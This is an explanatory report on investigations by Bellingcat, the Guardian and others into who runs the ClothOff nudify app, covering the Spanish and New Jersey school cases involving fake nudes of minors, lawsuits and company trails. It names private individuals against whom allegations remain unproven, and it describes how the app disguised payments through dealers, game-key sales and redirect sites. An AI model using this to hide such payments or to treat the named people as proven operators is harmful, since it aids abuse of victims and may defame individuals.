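# The Guardian's 2024 investigation into who runs the ClothOff nudify app

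## ClothOff and its hidden owners before February 2024

ClothOff is a nudify app, a service that uses artificial intelligence (AI) to turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude image. Most reports call it an app, but customers reach it mainly through a website and bots (automated accounts) on the messaging service Telegram. It became widely known in September 2023, after boys in a Spanish town used it to make fake nude images of girls they knew. These images are nonconsensual intimate imagery, which means sexual images, real or fake, made or shared without the consent of the person shown.

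Before February 2024, the public did not know who owned ClothOff. Two newsrooms published partial answers that month. The investigative group Bellingcat traced companies and payment accounts around the app in *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography*. The Guardian, a British newspaper, then named people it linked to ClothOff on 29 February.

### What a customer sees and pays

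In CBS News' *AI "nudify" sites lack transparency, researcher says*, from December 2024, Kolina Koltai, a senior researcher at Bellingcat, walked *60 Minutes* through the site. Visitors must first agree that they are 18 or older, will not use other people's photographs without permission, and will not upload pictures of anyone under 18. Once they click "accept", the site shows explicit pictures immediately, without verifying their age.

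The customer then uploads a photograph and gets back a nude version. The first image is free, and after that, prices range from $2 to $40. Customers can also pay for a "poses" feature, which puts the person in the photograph into sexual positions. Visitors without a picture can watch a free demonstration in which a clothed woman appears naked seconds later. The site also accepts pictures of men, but female nudes are far more popular, according to CBS News' *AI was used to turn a teen's photo into a nude image*.

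In 2023 ClothOff charged €10 for 25 images, according to Euronews' *Spanish town shocked by AI nudes of teenage girls* (2023). Its slogan then was "Undress anybody, undress girls for free". Customers buy coins or credits, then spend them on generating images. Bellingcat found that ClothOff also employed salespeople, whom it called "dealers", to sell coins in online chats at any hour.

David Chiu, the San Francisco city attorney, described in general terms how the technology works when he sued the owners of a group of nudify sites. According to his *Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Civil Penalties* (2024), some developers release their image-generating models for anyone to adapt, and other people then train those models further on pornographic pictures. The adapted model recognises the clothing and the body in a photograph, keeps the face, and replaces the clothed body with a nude one.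 Although the nude body is invented, the image causes harm because the face belongs to a real person whom others can recognise.

Chiu described a similar business model across the sites, which offered a few free images, or one blurred image, and then charged for more through credits. He alleged that the sites accepted any photograph without verifying that the person in it had consented, and that many failed to use available technology to detect pictures of minors. The site names are redacted in the public copy of his complaint, so readers cannot link any of these allegations specifically to ClothOff, although the allegations match what Koltai showed on camera.

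### Visits, people and followers

Early figures combine ClothOff with other undressing websites. Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, estimated that 24 million people in total visited such websites in September 2023, as Murphy (2023) reported in *‘Nudify’ apps that use AI to undress women in photos are soaring*.

In February 2024, Bellingcat reported tens of millions of visits over four months to ClothOff and three similar sites (Nudify, Undress and DrawNudes) combined. Bellingcat regards the four as one loose network. They had also set up dozens of Telegram groups, some with as many as 800,000 followers, but Bellingcat did not say which site the biggest groups served, and some followers may never have made an image. Chiu's total is higher, at over 200 million visits in the first six months of 2024, but it covers every site he sued. His complaint gives figures for single sites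 ranging from 133,924 visits to more than 32 million, and it is unclear which of them, if any, is ClothOff's.

Two later counts are for ClothOff alone. Graphika put the site's traffic at more than 3 million visits in November 2024, CBS News reported. The radio station New Jersey 101.5 later turned this into 3 million "users", which is a much bigger claim, since one person can visit many times. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025) gives 1.98 million visits to the main domain in October 2025, more than twice the monthly average from December 2024 to May 2025. That average must have been under a million, which would be a steep fall from November 2024 if the two counts measured the same thing. They may not have, because Indicator counted only the main domain, and Bellingcat had found copies of the site at many different addresses.

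Much of this traffic starts on mainstream social media. Providers advertise there but generate and sell the images on their own websites or on Telegram and Discord, according to Graphika's *A Revealing Picture*, from December 2023. ClothOff and its rivals also encourage customers to promote them, and CBS News found users posting their favourite before-and-after pictures. Koltai had seen nude images there of girls who were clearly still at high school. She traced some of the originals, including one from a school swim meet.

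### Almendralejo

Euronews (2023) described Almendralejo as a quiet town of 35,000 people in Extremadura, near the Portuguese border. In August or September 2023, a group of boys there took photographs from local girls' social media profiles, ran them through ClothOff and shared the results in WhatsApp groups. The girls found out when they returned to school after the summer. One 14-year-old told her mother, the well-known gynaecologist Miriam Al Adib, who made the case public on Instagram. Another mother told regional television that a boy had asked her daughter for money and sent her a nude picture when she refused.

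Counts of the victims differ. By 19 September the police had 11 complaints, all from minors, and had identified some suspects, according to AFP's *Spain probes AI generated fake nudes of minors* (2023). According to a BBC report from that month, held in the AI Incident Database, there were more than 20 victims, girls aged 11 to 17 in or near the town, and the parents of 28 girls had formed a support group. The court's figure, which is the firmest, was 20 girls between 11 and 15, according to Sánchez Benítez's *¿Es posible sancionar penalmente en España la difusión de las deepfakes pornográficas?* (2025).

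Lawyers at first doubted whether the boys had committed a crime under Spanish law. Manuel Cancio, a professor of criminal law in Madrid, told Euronews that the privacy offences fitted badly because a fake does not expose the girl's actual body. He thought an offence against moral integrity might work. On 20 June 2024 the juvenile court in Badajoz held 15 boys responsible for 20 offences of degrading treatment, which is an offence against moral integrity, and 20 of the heavier offence of distributing child pornography, which in Spanish law includes realistic fakes. The judge gave them a year's supervised probation, with teaching on sex, technology and equality, and had their phones wiped before they got them back. The data-protection agency later fined one boy €2,000, then cut the fine to €1,200. According to The Irish Times' *Spain issues fine for AI-generated sexual images in landmark sanction*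 (2025), it was the first sanction of its kind in Spain.

Sánchez Benítez reports that the court also took as proven that the boys used ClothOff's website and a Telegram bot, both of which they reached through links on Telegram. This makes Almendralejo the best-documented case of the app's use. It also shows that ClothOff could process images of minors in 2023, which undercuts the claim CBS News found on its site in December 2024 that "processing of minors is impossible". ClothOff may have added a filter since, but nobody replied when 60 Minutes emailed to ask for evidence. In March 2026 Spanish authorities were investigating ClothOff images of at least 18 underage pupils from a school in Almería, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Nudes of 18 Minors Spark Investigation in Almería* (2026).

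### Westfield High School

Singer (2024) reported in *Teen Girls Confront an Epidemic of Deepfake Nudes in Schools* that, a month after the Spanish case broke, tenth-grade girls at Westfield High School in New Jersey learned that male classmates had made and shared explicit fakes of them. Francesca Mani, then 14, heard her name over the school loudspeaker and went to the principal's office, where staff told her she was one of the girls targeted. She never saw the picture. The principal wrote to parents that afternoon that the school believed the images were gone, but Mani's mother doubted that anyone could know this.

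ClothOff's part in the Westfield case is less certain than in the Spanish one. The evidence for it comes from a lawsuit that another of the girls brought against a classmate in early 2024. CBS News, citing that suit, reported that a boy had uploaded Instagram photographs to ClothOff and that several pupils saw at least one of the fakes on Snapchat. *Student Files Federal Suit After AI Image Manipulation* (Moen, 2024), in the local newspaper, is more cautious, reporting that the girl's side suggested the boy had "likely" used a particular undressing app.

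No criminal court examined the point, because the authorities brought no charges. The families learned why in January 2024, and Moen quotes the reasons from the girl's complaint: investigators could not use the information that the school had gathered, and potential witnesses would not talk to them or hand over their devices. A federal judge did order the boy not to share the images or delete anything from his phone. (A New Jersey teenager has since sued the app itself, as told in Indicator's *Taking an AI nudifier to court*.)

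### How the owners stayed out of sight

During this period, a blog about AI carried an exclusive interview with the "CEO" of ClothOff, a man who seems not to exist, and another with the "Founder" of Undress, each with a portrait. Bellingcat thought that the answers read like ChatGPT output and that the portraits looked AI-generated. The blog's owner told Bellingcat that the two companies had supplied the pictures and that his staff had done the interviews by email, without ever meeting the subjects. He had thought the companies were credible because the "press" sections of their websites claimed coverage in the BBC, Forbes and other major outlets. Bellingcat judged those claims to be untrue. The owner then took the ClothOff interview down.

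The portrait looks computer-generated, but that is a judgment by eye, and the blog's owner conceded it for only one of the two pictures. The email-only interview is perhaps more telling, because the blog had no evidence that the man was real beyond what ClothOff had sent it.

The company details on ClothOff's sites also did little to identify its owners. The main site listed one company as its owner, while Bellingcat found older copies of at least three ClothOff sites that listed another. Such a company may be a shell company, which has little or no business of its own and can hide who owns or earns from another business. Many of the companies around the four sites also used virtual offices, which are rented postal addresses that let a company register in a city where it has no premises. One was in a free-trade zone in the United Arab Emirates, where Bellingcat could not look up who had registered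 it. ClothOff was still giving unreliable company details after the exposure. By December 2024 its site gave the name Grupo Digital and an address in Buenos Aires. When 60 Minutes went there, it found the office of a YouTube channel about politics, where the employee at the door had never heard of ClothOff.

ClothOff also disguised its payments, partly by passing them through redirect sites. These are websites, often posing as unrelated shops, that process a payment so that the payment company does not see what the customer is buying. This concealment makes it hard to tell whether a named person is an operator, meaning someone who controls or profits from the app, or someone who only works for it or appears in its records.

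The pupils were easier to identify because they had shared the pictures with people who knew them, in group chats that other children could show to a parent or the police. In Almendralejo, the victims, suspects and phones were all in one small town under one court, which probably explains why the police had suspects so early. In Westfield, the girl's family knew which boy to sue, but the criminal case still failed when witnesses did not hand over their devices.

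An investigator who starts from the app has much less evidence to work with. A boy's phone may show which site he used, but the site leads only to rented addresses and to companies in several countries. Web hosts and payment firms abroad hold the records that might identify the owners. Chiu could subpoena such records, but even he began by suing five of the site owners as "Doe" because he did not know their names. He told the Associated Press that his office did not yet know who operated a number of the sites or where the operators worked. The agency's report on the suit, *Boys are taking images of female classmates and using AI to deepfake* (O'Brien and Hadero, 2024), adds that one unnamed service had claimed by email that its chief executive "moves throughout the USA" but would give no evidence for this.

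Regulators also had little power over the app. In January 2024 the European Commission told a Spanish member of the European Parliament that the app used in Almendralejo did not appear to fall under the EU's new online safety rules, because it was not a big enough platform. It was still online in August 2024, two months after the 15 boys were given probation. Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford University, told O'Brien and Hadero that even if the owners never came to court, San Francisco might be able to close some of the sites through court orders to the companies that host them, register their addresses or process their payments.

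## The payment and company trail published in February 2024

Bellingcat published its article on 23 February 2024, six days before the Guardian. Its researchers worked from public evidence, mainly the websites of ClothOff, Nudify, Undress and DrawNudes, their payment pages, and company registers in several countries. They linked the four services to one another more firmly than to any owner. The article does not mention the Belarusian siblings whom the Guardian named the following week.

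### How Bellingcat linked the four services

Each service used many web addresses with the same name but different endings. Bellingcat used a commercial database of domain registrations to list these addresses and visited each one. The pages had very similar layouts. Some Undress addresses forwarded visitors to ClothOff, and one site with "Nudify" in its address carried an Undress banner.

The researchers also inspected the code of the payment pages and found that all four services used the same template. Three of the pages listed Golden Falcon, the company in the United Arab Emirates whose registration Bellingcat could not look up, and the fourth listed a British company, GG Technology Ltd.

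The researchers then checked where the sites were hosted. Many websites share a server with thousands of unrelated ones, so a shared server is often weak evidence that sites are connected. But some of these sites were on dedicated servers, which normally serve a single customer. One dedicated server hosted 35 domains with names that included "Clothoff", "Undress" and similar words, and most of the domains on it had resolved there on the same two dates in 2023. It also held a copy of an unrelated AI writing service, which Bellingcat later found in use as a redirect site.

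Some of these clues are weak on their own. Anyone can copy a page design, and a forwarding address shows only that whoever controls it wants to send visitors to ClothOff, perhaps for a commission. The dedicated server is better evidence, because somebody had to put all those sites on it, though that person could have been a hired technician.

The strongest link is a shared payment account, and it connects only two of the four services. Buyers who chose to pay in cryptocurrency on ClothOff or DrawNudes reached the same Coinbase account, called "ClothOffAI". Bellingcat reported no shared account for Undress or Nudify, which may be why it described the four services as "loosely affiliated" rather than as one business.

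### A disguised purchase

Most mainstream payment companies ban the sale of nonconsensual intimate imagery, and many ban adult services altogether, so ClothOff had to disguise its sales. Bellingcat traced one method that used G2A, a large online marketplace for video games.

A buyer who wanted coins contacted one of ClothOff's dealers in an online chat. The dealer sent the buyer to a G2A listing for a game key, a code that unlocks a copy of a game. After the buyer paid, the dealer added coins to the buyer's ClothOff account. The transaction looked like an ordinary game sale to G2A and the company that processed the payment.

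The seller's account had thousands of sales and positive reviews, but it is unclear how many sales were for coins, so ClothOff's earnings there cannot be calculated from the total. G2A told Bellingcat that it admits only verified businesses and audits them periodically. G2A suspended this account and a second one that sold some of the same keys under identical titles, and said it was reporting both to the authorities.

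ClothOff also accepted "skins", decorative video game items that players trade for money. Its payment page sent buyers to the trading site Skinsback, where they could exchange skins for coins. Skinsback closed ClothOff's account after the article came out. A Telegram bot directed customers to a seller on another gaming marketplace, and that seller made about 200 sales of image credits in one week. Bellingcat did not give the price or say which of the four services the bot belonged to.

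Other payments went through redirect sites that had nothing to do with games. One ClothOff dealer supplied a link to what looked like a computer repair business, which took the money through PayPal. Another offered an individual's PayPal account. The researchers found Nudify using the card processor Stripe in a similar way, while Undress sent customers to a monthly subscription on Patreon, a site where people pay to support artists and writers. The available payment methods depended on the buyer's country and changed every few weeks or months.

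Payment companies usually acted once someone told them about an account, but the sales continued. PayPal told *60 Minutes* in December 2024 that it had banned ClothOff a year earlier, according to CBS News. If so, the ban came only about two months before Bellingcat found dealers using PayPal. ClothOff's site still offered PayPal when *60 Minutes* checked, and by then Koltai had found redirect sites that pretended to sell flowers and photography lessons. PayPal said it closed the accounts of such sites when it found them, but ClothOff often created new ones.

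The game sales were more useful to Bellingcat for tracing the owners than payments to a dealer's own account, because G2A's sellers had to be businesses and each seller's profile named a company.

### From the game seller to GG Technology

According to its profile, the account that the ClothOff dealer had used belonged to Aurora Borealis, a company registered in Delaware. The company's chief executive was Vitalii Ionov, a Russian entrepreneur living in Valencia, Spain. The second suspended account listed a New Zealand company, Battlekeys Limited. Bellingcat found in New Zealand's company register that Ionov held 96 of Battlekeys' 100 shares in 2023.

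Ionov also described himself on LinkedIn as a board member of GGSel, a Russia-based marketplace for video game content. Some old copies of GGSel's website supported a connection, as they listed a Valencia company whose sole director was Ionov. Other copies, from March to May 2023, listed GG Technology as the owner. By February 2024 the site named a Russian company instead.

One of the four payment pages listed GG Technology, as did DrawNudes. Bellingcat could therefore link ClothOff's game sales to Ionov, Ionov to GGSel, and GGSel to DrawNudes through GG Technology.

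The British company register does not name Ionov. A man living in Ukraine set up GG Technology in April 2022 and moved its address to a London virtual office that June. He was its only listed owner and sole director. Ionov's connection to the company therefore depends on the old GGSel pages.

The evidence tying ClothOff's payments to Aurora Borealis is fairly good, because a dealer directly sent ClothOff customers to the first G2A account and G2A says it verifies its sellers. The later links are weaker, since they rely on two websites having listed the same company at different times. Even the first link would not show that Ionov is an operator, because a business that sells game keys could handle someone else's payments for a fee. Bellingcat wrote only that he "may be behind" the network. Neither he nor his companies replied to its questions.

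The Guardian's payment trail also included a company registered in London. Bellingcat does not identify it in its article, even in a later update that discusses the Guardian's investigation. It may not be GG Technology or Itai Tech Ltd, the two companies with London virtual offices in Bellingcat's own trail.

### Does a name on a website show who owns it?

Bellingcat recovered older copies of ClothOff sites from Google's cache that named a company called Itai Tech, which also appeared on Undress and Nudify sites. The company was registered in Britain in August 2023, and the register lists a woman from Latvia as its only owner. The researchers searched social networks for someone with the same name, age and country, trying different spellings. They found a woman who had moved to Thailand and described herself as an investment consultant for a real estate company. She did not reply. The match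 is plausible, but it cannot show whether she ran the company, lent it her name or knew which websites listed it.

ClothOff's main site listed BS Europe OÜ, a private limited company in Estonia. Using the address on the site, Bellingcat found the company in the Estonian register, which listed its sole owner as Serhii Cheromush, a Ukrainian-born businessman who said he had moved to Los Angeles in 2021. He did not respond before publication.

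Cheromush responded a year later, in February 2025. He told Bellingcat that ClothOff was using his company's name without permission and that he did not know how to get it removed. He said that BS Europe had never owned the sites or taken money from their users, and he called the people behind them "scammers". He also said that he had helped the Guardian identify those people, and complained that Bellingcat's article made him look like a participant.

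Bellingcat added his reply to the article, with a note saying that it had published two weeks before the Guardian. The two articles are dated 23 and 29 February, only six days apart. Bellingcat still published first, so it could not have reported his help with an investigation that had not yet come out. It does not report any confirmation from the Guardian that he helped, so his own account is the only evidence given.

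His explanation is quite possible. The Estonian register is public, so anybody could have copied the company's name and address from it. The company also dates from early 2016, more than seven years before ClothOff became widely known. Datreal, a company-data site, lists the company's net revenue as €55,974 and its profit as €700. Those figures would be tiny for a business with ClothOff's traffic, but they are weak evidence either way, because money sent through dealers and redirect sites might never have appeared in the company's accounts.

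The trail also contains other clearly false names and addresses. A video game site that listed GG Technology also listed the Cyprus affiliate of the accounting firm Ernst & Young, which told Bellingcat it had no connection with any of the businesses. The name soon disappeared from the page. Aurora Borealis advertised a partnership with G2A that G2A said did not exist. Two sites gave Itai Tech a fake American address with a British postcode, and ClothOff later gave a Buenos Aires address where it had no office.

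During Bellingcat's investigation, DrawNudes kept operating but replaced GG Technology's name on its website with that of Sol Ecom, a Florida company. Sol Ecom's only owner had many other ventures, at least on paper, including a concrete business, a company selling Muslim prayer beads and websites selling pet toys. He did not reply either.

The lawsuit that the San Francisco City Attorney brought in August 2024 offers a partial check on these names. Sol Ecom and Itai Tech are defendants, but BS Europe and GG Technology are not. The City Attorney's *Second Amended Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Civil Penalties* (2025) gives the website names missing from the first version.

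| Company | Place of registration | Where Bellingcat found its name | Sites it owns, according to the San Francisco City Attorney |
|---|---|---|---|
| GG Technology Ltd | United Kingdom | DrawNudes, a payment page and two gaming sites | Not a defendant |
| Itai Tech Ltd | United Kingdom | Undress, Nudify and older copies of ClothOff sites | Four Undress sites and one other |
| BS Europe OÜ | Estonia | ClothOff's main site | Not a defendant |
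| Sol Ecom Inc. | Florida | DrawNudes | DrawNudes and, "on information and belief", ClothOff |

Chiu alleged "on information and belief" that Sol Ecom owned ClothOff, meaning that he thought the claim was true but did not assert it from direct knowledge. He stated without that qualification that the company owned DrawNudes. The first complaint attributed only one website to Sol Ecom, and the description of that site closely matches that of DrawNudes in the later version, so Chiu seems to have added the ClothOff claim after he first sued.

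That claim fits the shared Coinbase account and a smaller detail in San Francisco City Attorney David Chiu's complaint, which quotes the same invitation, "Have someone to undress?", from both sites. But it does not fit the company names on ClothOff's own pages. Bellingcat and Chiu together connected three companies to ClothOff, and the one its main site listed in February 2024 is not the one Chiu thinks owns it.

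The Itai Tech lead was better supported. Like Bellingcat, Chiu connected the company to Undress, although he may have relied partly on the same public records. He did not say that Itai Tech owned ClothOff, and he attributed a Nudify site to another Estonian company, Defirex. If he is right, at least three companies owned the four services between them, which would fit a loose network but not a single registered owner.

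The courts may never test the evidence about Itai Tech. In Indicator's *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, Chiu said he expected a default judgment against the company. A court can issue one without a trial over ownership when a defendant does not respond.

A company's name on a nudify app is therefore a reason to look further, but it needs support from something the company controls. A bank or payment account in the company's name would be much better evidence, as would a hosting contract or domain registration it had paid for. Bellingcat found nothing of this kind for BS Europe, so its article does not establish that Cheromush had any part in ClothOff.

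### Payments and clusters of operators in 2026

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and online harms, found in a much larger survey that the methods Bellingcat described have since become common. ISD's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) covers 181 websites with a combined total of more than 40 million unique visitors a month. ISD's researchers examined 28 of them in detail, following the payment steps without buying anything or generating images. They did not name the sites, so their findings describe ClothOff's market and may not apply to ClothOff itself.

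The researchers detected Square on 39 sites and PayPal on 20, but did not check whether these options worked. In the closer examination, they found card payments routed through cryptocurrency companies. The customer sees what looks like an ordinary card checkout, but the site receives cryptocurrency, which makes it harder for card companies to recognise the seller and cut it off. At least four of the 28 sites also took Telegram Stars, a currency that Telegram users can buy through Apple's and Google's app stores.

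Sites also still used dealers. One with more than a million visitors a month had them collect money through personal accounts on services such as Venmo, Cash App and Revolut. It recruited them with a public Google form that advertised earnings of $1,000 to $5,000 a month. ISD presumed that the dealers kept part of each payment and forwarded the rest. This closely resembles the system Bellingcat had found at ClothOff two years earlier, except that the dealers' pay is now public.

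ISD also found that fewer groups run these sites than there are domains. Registration records hid the owner's identity for 80% of the domains, so the researchers looked for features the sites shared. Identical favicons, the small icons that browsers show beside a page's title, pointed to at least 12 clusters among the 28 sites and their related domains. The researchers found five more clusters through shared internet addresses and five matches through shared contact emails. In three cases, the terms of service confirmed that the same company was behind the sites.

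These clues require the same caution as Bellingcat's. An icon is as easy to copy as a page design, and some of the shared internet addresses belonged to Vercel, a hosting company with many unrelated customers. Matching emails and terms of service are stronger evidence, because customers rely on them to reach whoever runs the site. ISD concluded that operators run several sites partly to reach different groups of customers and partly to stay online when one address goes down.

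The researchers could identify only 14 companies in the sample, with registrations in places including Argentina, Hong Kong and the Seychelles. None was registered in a single country with transparent ownership. One of the busiest sites used a company registered in both England and Belize, with terms of service under Estonian law. The site used one business to collect customers' money and another to provide the service. The English registrations included a residential address in Norwich, where Itai Tech had its registered office, according to the San Francisco City Attorney. ISD does not name the company, and the shared city is not enough to identify it as Itai Tech.

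## The people the Guardian named and the denials

Bellingcat had followed companies and payment accounts, while The Guardian looked for the people behind ClothOff, and its podcast staff did most of the work. Michael Safi, host of the newspaper's daily podcast *Today in Focus*, spent six months trying to find them, according to the episode notes of *Black Box* (2024), The Guardian's podcast series about people's encounters with AI. The ClothOff episode came out on 7 March 2024, so he must have started around the time the Almendralejo case became public.

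The Guardian published its written article on 29 February, a week before that episode. Safi, Alex Atack, Joshua Kelly, Philip McMahon and Luke Hoyland shared the byline. Safi was also the podcast's reporter, Atack its producer and Kelly its executive producer, according to InPublishing's *Guardian launches new podcast series*. The article and the episode therefore come from one investigation, and neither independently confirms the other.

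Podcasting Today's *The Guardian launches podcast exploring collision between AI and us* confirms that the series began on the same day as the article. It opened with a prologue about a lonely woman and her AI companion, and only one of the six main episodes deals with ClothOff. The Guardian repeated that 46-minute episode on 11 March on *Today in Focus*, one of its most popular podcasts.

The Guardian claimed more in its publicity for the series than in its episode notes. InPublishing quoted Nicole Jackson, the head of audio, who commissioned *Black Box*, as describing "hunting down Russian coders who are using AI to wreak havoc". Yet the two people whom later reports connect with the investigation apparently live in Belarus. Jackson may have meant other staff, or Russian speakers in general. The episode notes name nobody and do not claim that Safi found the owner. According to the notes,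 he "has been trying to find out" who was behind the company, and the search left him with the bigger question of whether AI will make it impossible to tell fact from fiction.

### Alaiksandr Babichau and Dasha Babicheva

Indicator reported in 2025 that the Guardian's investigation had linked two siblings, Alaiksandr Babichau and Dasha Babicheva, to ClothOff. Indicator mentioned this in one sentence of an article about a lawsuit and did not describe the Guardian's evidence.

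A New Jersey teenager brought the lawsuit against the app in October 2025. Her lawyers allege that the siblings are in Minsk, the capital of Belarus, and that they developed ClothOff, maintain it and oversee its operations. New Jersey 101.5 shortened this to "the app's developers" and wrote that both "apparently" live in Minsk. The shorter version is a weaker allegation because a developer may be a hired programmer, while someone who oversees operations has at least some authority over other people. Neither outlet says whether the lawyers had their own evidence or relied on the Guardian's.

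The Guardian also reported that ClothOff had staff in Belarus, Russia and Ukraine. Independent coverage does not give their number or jobs, or explain how the Guardian located them. If the finding is right, records of payments to the staff would be some of the best evidence of who was in charge. Their location is much weaker evidence, because an owner can hire programmers anywhere.

The most important step in the Guardian's reasoning is linking the app to the siblings. That link cannot be assessed from these reports, because they do not show whether it rested on documents, online accounts, payments or witnesses. They also do not show whether or how the siblings were connected to the London company in the Guardian's payment trail. Serhii Cheromush, who says he helped the Guardian, may have been one of the witnesses, but he had a reason to direct attention away from his own company.

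Anyone searching for the pair in a company register or on a social network has to try several combinations of names and spellings, and each one can bring up unrelated people. "Babichau" follows Belarusian spelling and "Babicheva" follows Russian, while "Dasha" is a familiar form of Darya. The brother's first name is usually spelled "Aliaksandr" in Latin script, so the version in Indicator's article may be a mistake.

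Neither Indicator nor New Jersey 101.5 quotes a reply from either sibling or mentions having asked for one. The two may have answered the Guardian or spoken to Russian- or Belarusian-language media. If they have stayed silent, that would prove little, because they may never have received the questions or a lawyer may have advised them not to answer. Cheromush's early silence turned out not to be an admission, since he later issued a denial.

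### What a link between a person and the app can mean

Indicator describes the Guardian's finding with the word "linked", which could mean at least four things, each needing its own evidence: that an online account connected with the app bears a person's name, that the person uses that account, that the person works for the app, or that the person controls the app.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What would remain uncertain |
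|---|---|---|
| An account bears the person's name | A dated copy of the profile or payment page that shows the name | Whether somebody else typed the name, or shares it |
| The person uses the account | A phone number, device or login record that leads to the person, or the person's own admission | What the person does for the app, if anything |
| The person works for the app | Regular pay, a contract, work messages, or access to its code or servers | Who gives the orders and keeps the profit |
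| The person controls the app | Power over its money, web addresses and staff, shown by bank records or by orders that others followed | Whether other people share control |

A name on an account is easy to document but also easy to fake, because many services let users call themselves anything. An account at a bank or payment company that has checked the customer's passport is better evidence, though people lend and sell verified accounts. Bellingcat found a doubtful "CEO" and changing company names at ClothOff, so a name that ClothOff displays is weak evidence. A name that it tried to hide, and that turns up in a payment record or an old file, is usually more informative, although somebody could have planted it.

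Showing that a person uses an account normally takes records that journalists cannot demand. Telegram, for example, may hold the phone number behind a profile, and a web host may know which internet addresses its customer logged in from. Reporters have to rely on visible evidence, such as original photographs that only the account's owner is likely to have, or a phone number the person uses elsewhere. Copied photographs don't help, because an impostor could also copy them.

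Evidence that someone worked for ClothOff has to show more than contact with the app or a single payment from it. A freelance designer might receive one transfer and never learn what the customer sells. The involvement of ClothOff's dealers is clearer because they knew what they were selling, but a dealer may pass most of the money on to the owner, whose name would not appear in the dealer's payment records.

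Control is the hardest of the four to prove from outside. Bank records showing that a person withdrew the profits, or messages in which the person set prices, hired staff and gave instructions that others followed, would be stronger evidence than a job title or passwords. A hired administrator may hold every password a business has. A silent investor who only takes a share of the profits would also be an operator, but financial records might be the only evidence of that role.

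Inferring that someone controls an app from their name on an account becomes less certain with each step. Suppose, for illustration, that the name is certain and that each further claim is 80% likely if the one before it is true. The chance that the person uses the account, works for the app and also controls it is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. Direct evidence of control avoids this problem because it does not depend on the earlier steps. The absence of a name does not clear anyone, because an owner may have no account in their own name.

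The allegations against the siblings fall under the last two claims. Developing and maintaining an app is working for it, while overseeing its operations is close to controlling it. The lawyers would need different evidence for each allegation. For instance, code that Babichau or Babicheva had written could support the allegation that they developed and maintained the app, but it would not show whether they oversaw its operations. The independent reports do not describe what the Guardian found, so they do not show which of the four claims its evidence could support.

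### ClothOff's answers about minors

ClothOff has answered some questions from the press, but the answers that Indicator and CBS News quote are about what the app can do, not who owns it. The fullest is a statement to Fox News about the teenager's lawsuit. Indicator quotes ClothOff as saying it was "technically impossible" to use the service to create child sexual abuse material. ClothOff also said that it blocks any attempt to make images of minors or of people who have not consented, and that its safety measures are "more serious" than those of most social networks. It compared the criticism to the early reaction to the photo editor Photoshop.

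Indicator attributes the statement to ClothOff without naming a person, so readers cannot tell whether whoever wrote it had ever seen the system that generates the images.

The Almendralejo ruling contradicts the claim about minors for 2023. The New Jersey lawsuit lists 21 victims in Almendralejo, aged 11 to 17, according to New Jersey 101.5. The court's figure is slightly different, but one such image is enough to show that making them was possible. The teenager in the lawsuit was 14 in the photograph, so her case would be another example, but ClothOff's part in it is still an allegation. Mealey's *Minor Sues Over ClothOff AI That Turns Images Into ‘Hyperrealistic’ Porn* (2025) reports that her lawyers also allege that the site lacks the safeguards needed to prevent such images.

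ClothOff made its statement in the present tense, two years after those images, so it might have added a filter in between. Software can estimate a person's age from a face and refuse the picture if the estimate is too low. These estimates are least reliable near the age limit, because a 17-year-old and a 19-year-old can look the same age. A filter strict enough to stop every picture of a 17-year-old would also reject many pictures of adults. A company could truthfully say that it blocks most pictures of children, but "technically impossible" would be true only if the filter never missed one.

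Outsiders cannot easily check whether ClothOff's filter blocks pictures of children, because a researcher who uploaded a real child's photograph might commit a serious crime if the filter failed. ClothOff could help by naming the age-checking system it uses, publishing its error rates or letting an authorised body test it. The teenager's lawyers also allege that several other nudify apps send their customers' pictures through ClothOff's software, which Indicator says would be a big revelation if the lawsuit confirmed it. A filter on ClothOff's own website might not catch those pictures.

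The claim to block images of people who have not consented is even harder to believe. A photograph may contain clues to a person's age, but it can't show whether the person agreed to this use of it. To check, ClothOff would have to contact the person shown, or at least match the face to a customer who had proved their identity. The condition about permission that visitors had to accept in 2024 does neither. The service also promises to "undress anyone", which contradicts the claim.

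On its website, ClothOff has put the responsibility on its customers. In a disclaimer quoted by Fox News, the company concedes that making "deepnude" images "raises ethical considerations" and encourages users to respect other people's privacy. The disclaimer does not disprove the statement, since a careful company might both warn its users and block misuse. But if the software really refused every picture of a person who had not consented, customers would have little opportunity to ignore the warning. The Photoshop comparison is also weak, because it suits a general tool that some customers misuse, and ClothOff's main product is fake nudes.

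The 2026 investigation in Almería may provide a newer test of the company's claim. If the Spanish authorities establish that anyone used ClothOff after its statement to Fox News to make the images of pupils there, the claim was false when the company made it, regardless of any filter it had added since 2023.

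## How later reporting and lawsuits bear on the findings

Later work on ClothOff bears on the Guardian's finding mainly where other investigators had their own sources, because a lawsuit that repeats a newspaper's finding adds no evidence for it. Several investigators did have their own sources, but most were looking for the company that owned the app rather than the people who controlled it.

### San Francisco's suit

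San Francisco City Attorney David Chiu announced his suit on 15 August 2024, five and a half months after the Guardian's article. According to his office's *City Attorney sues most-visited websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2024), he sued the owners of 16 sites under state and federal laws against deepfake pornography, revenge pornography and child pornography. He also sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets public lawyers seek penalties from a business for almost any unlawful practice. He asked the court to remove the sites and permanently bar their owners from this conduct.

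ClothOff was reportedly one of the 16 sites, with its owner listed in the complaint only as "Doe", a placeholder that the plaintiff can later replace with the real name. Chiu's lawyers could have read the names the Guardian had already published. Their use of a placeholder suggests that they did not think the article was enough evidence to name an owner in court, though they may still have thought it was right. They needed a defendant who legally owned the site and whom a judge could order to close it, and a person "linked" to an app may not be its legal owner.

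The 2025 version of the complaint alleged that ClothOff's owner was Sol Ecom, the Florida company that also appeared on DrawNudes' website. This allegation seems independent of the Guardian's reporting, since Chiu could subpoena records that a newspaper can't, but it may have drawn on Bellingcat, which had published Sol Ecom's name six months before he sued.

The allegations about Sol Ecom and the siblings could both be true, because a company in Florida can collect money for people in Minsk. Evidence of where Sol Ecom sent its money could show whether the two allegations are connected, but Chiu has not made any public.

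### The Buenos Aires address

CBS News journalists went to the Buenos Aires address themselves in December 2024, so their check was independent of the Guardian. They showed that ClothOff had no office there. A company called Grupo Digital might still exist elsewhere, so the visit casts more doubt on the address than on the name, and it provides no evidence about the siblings.

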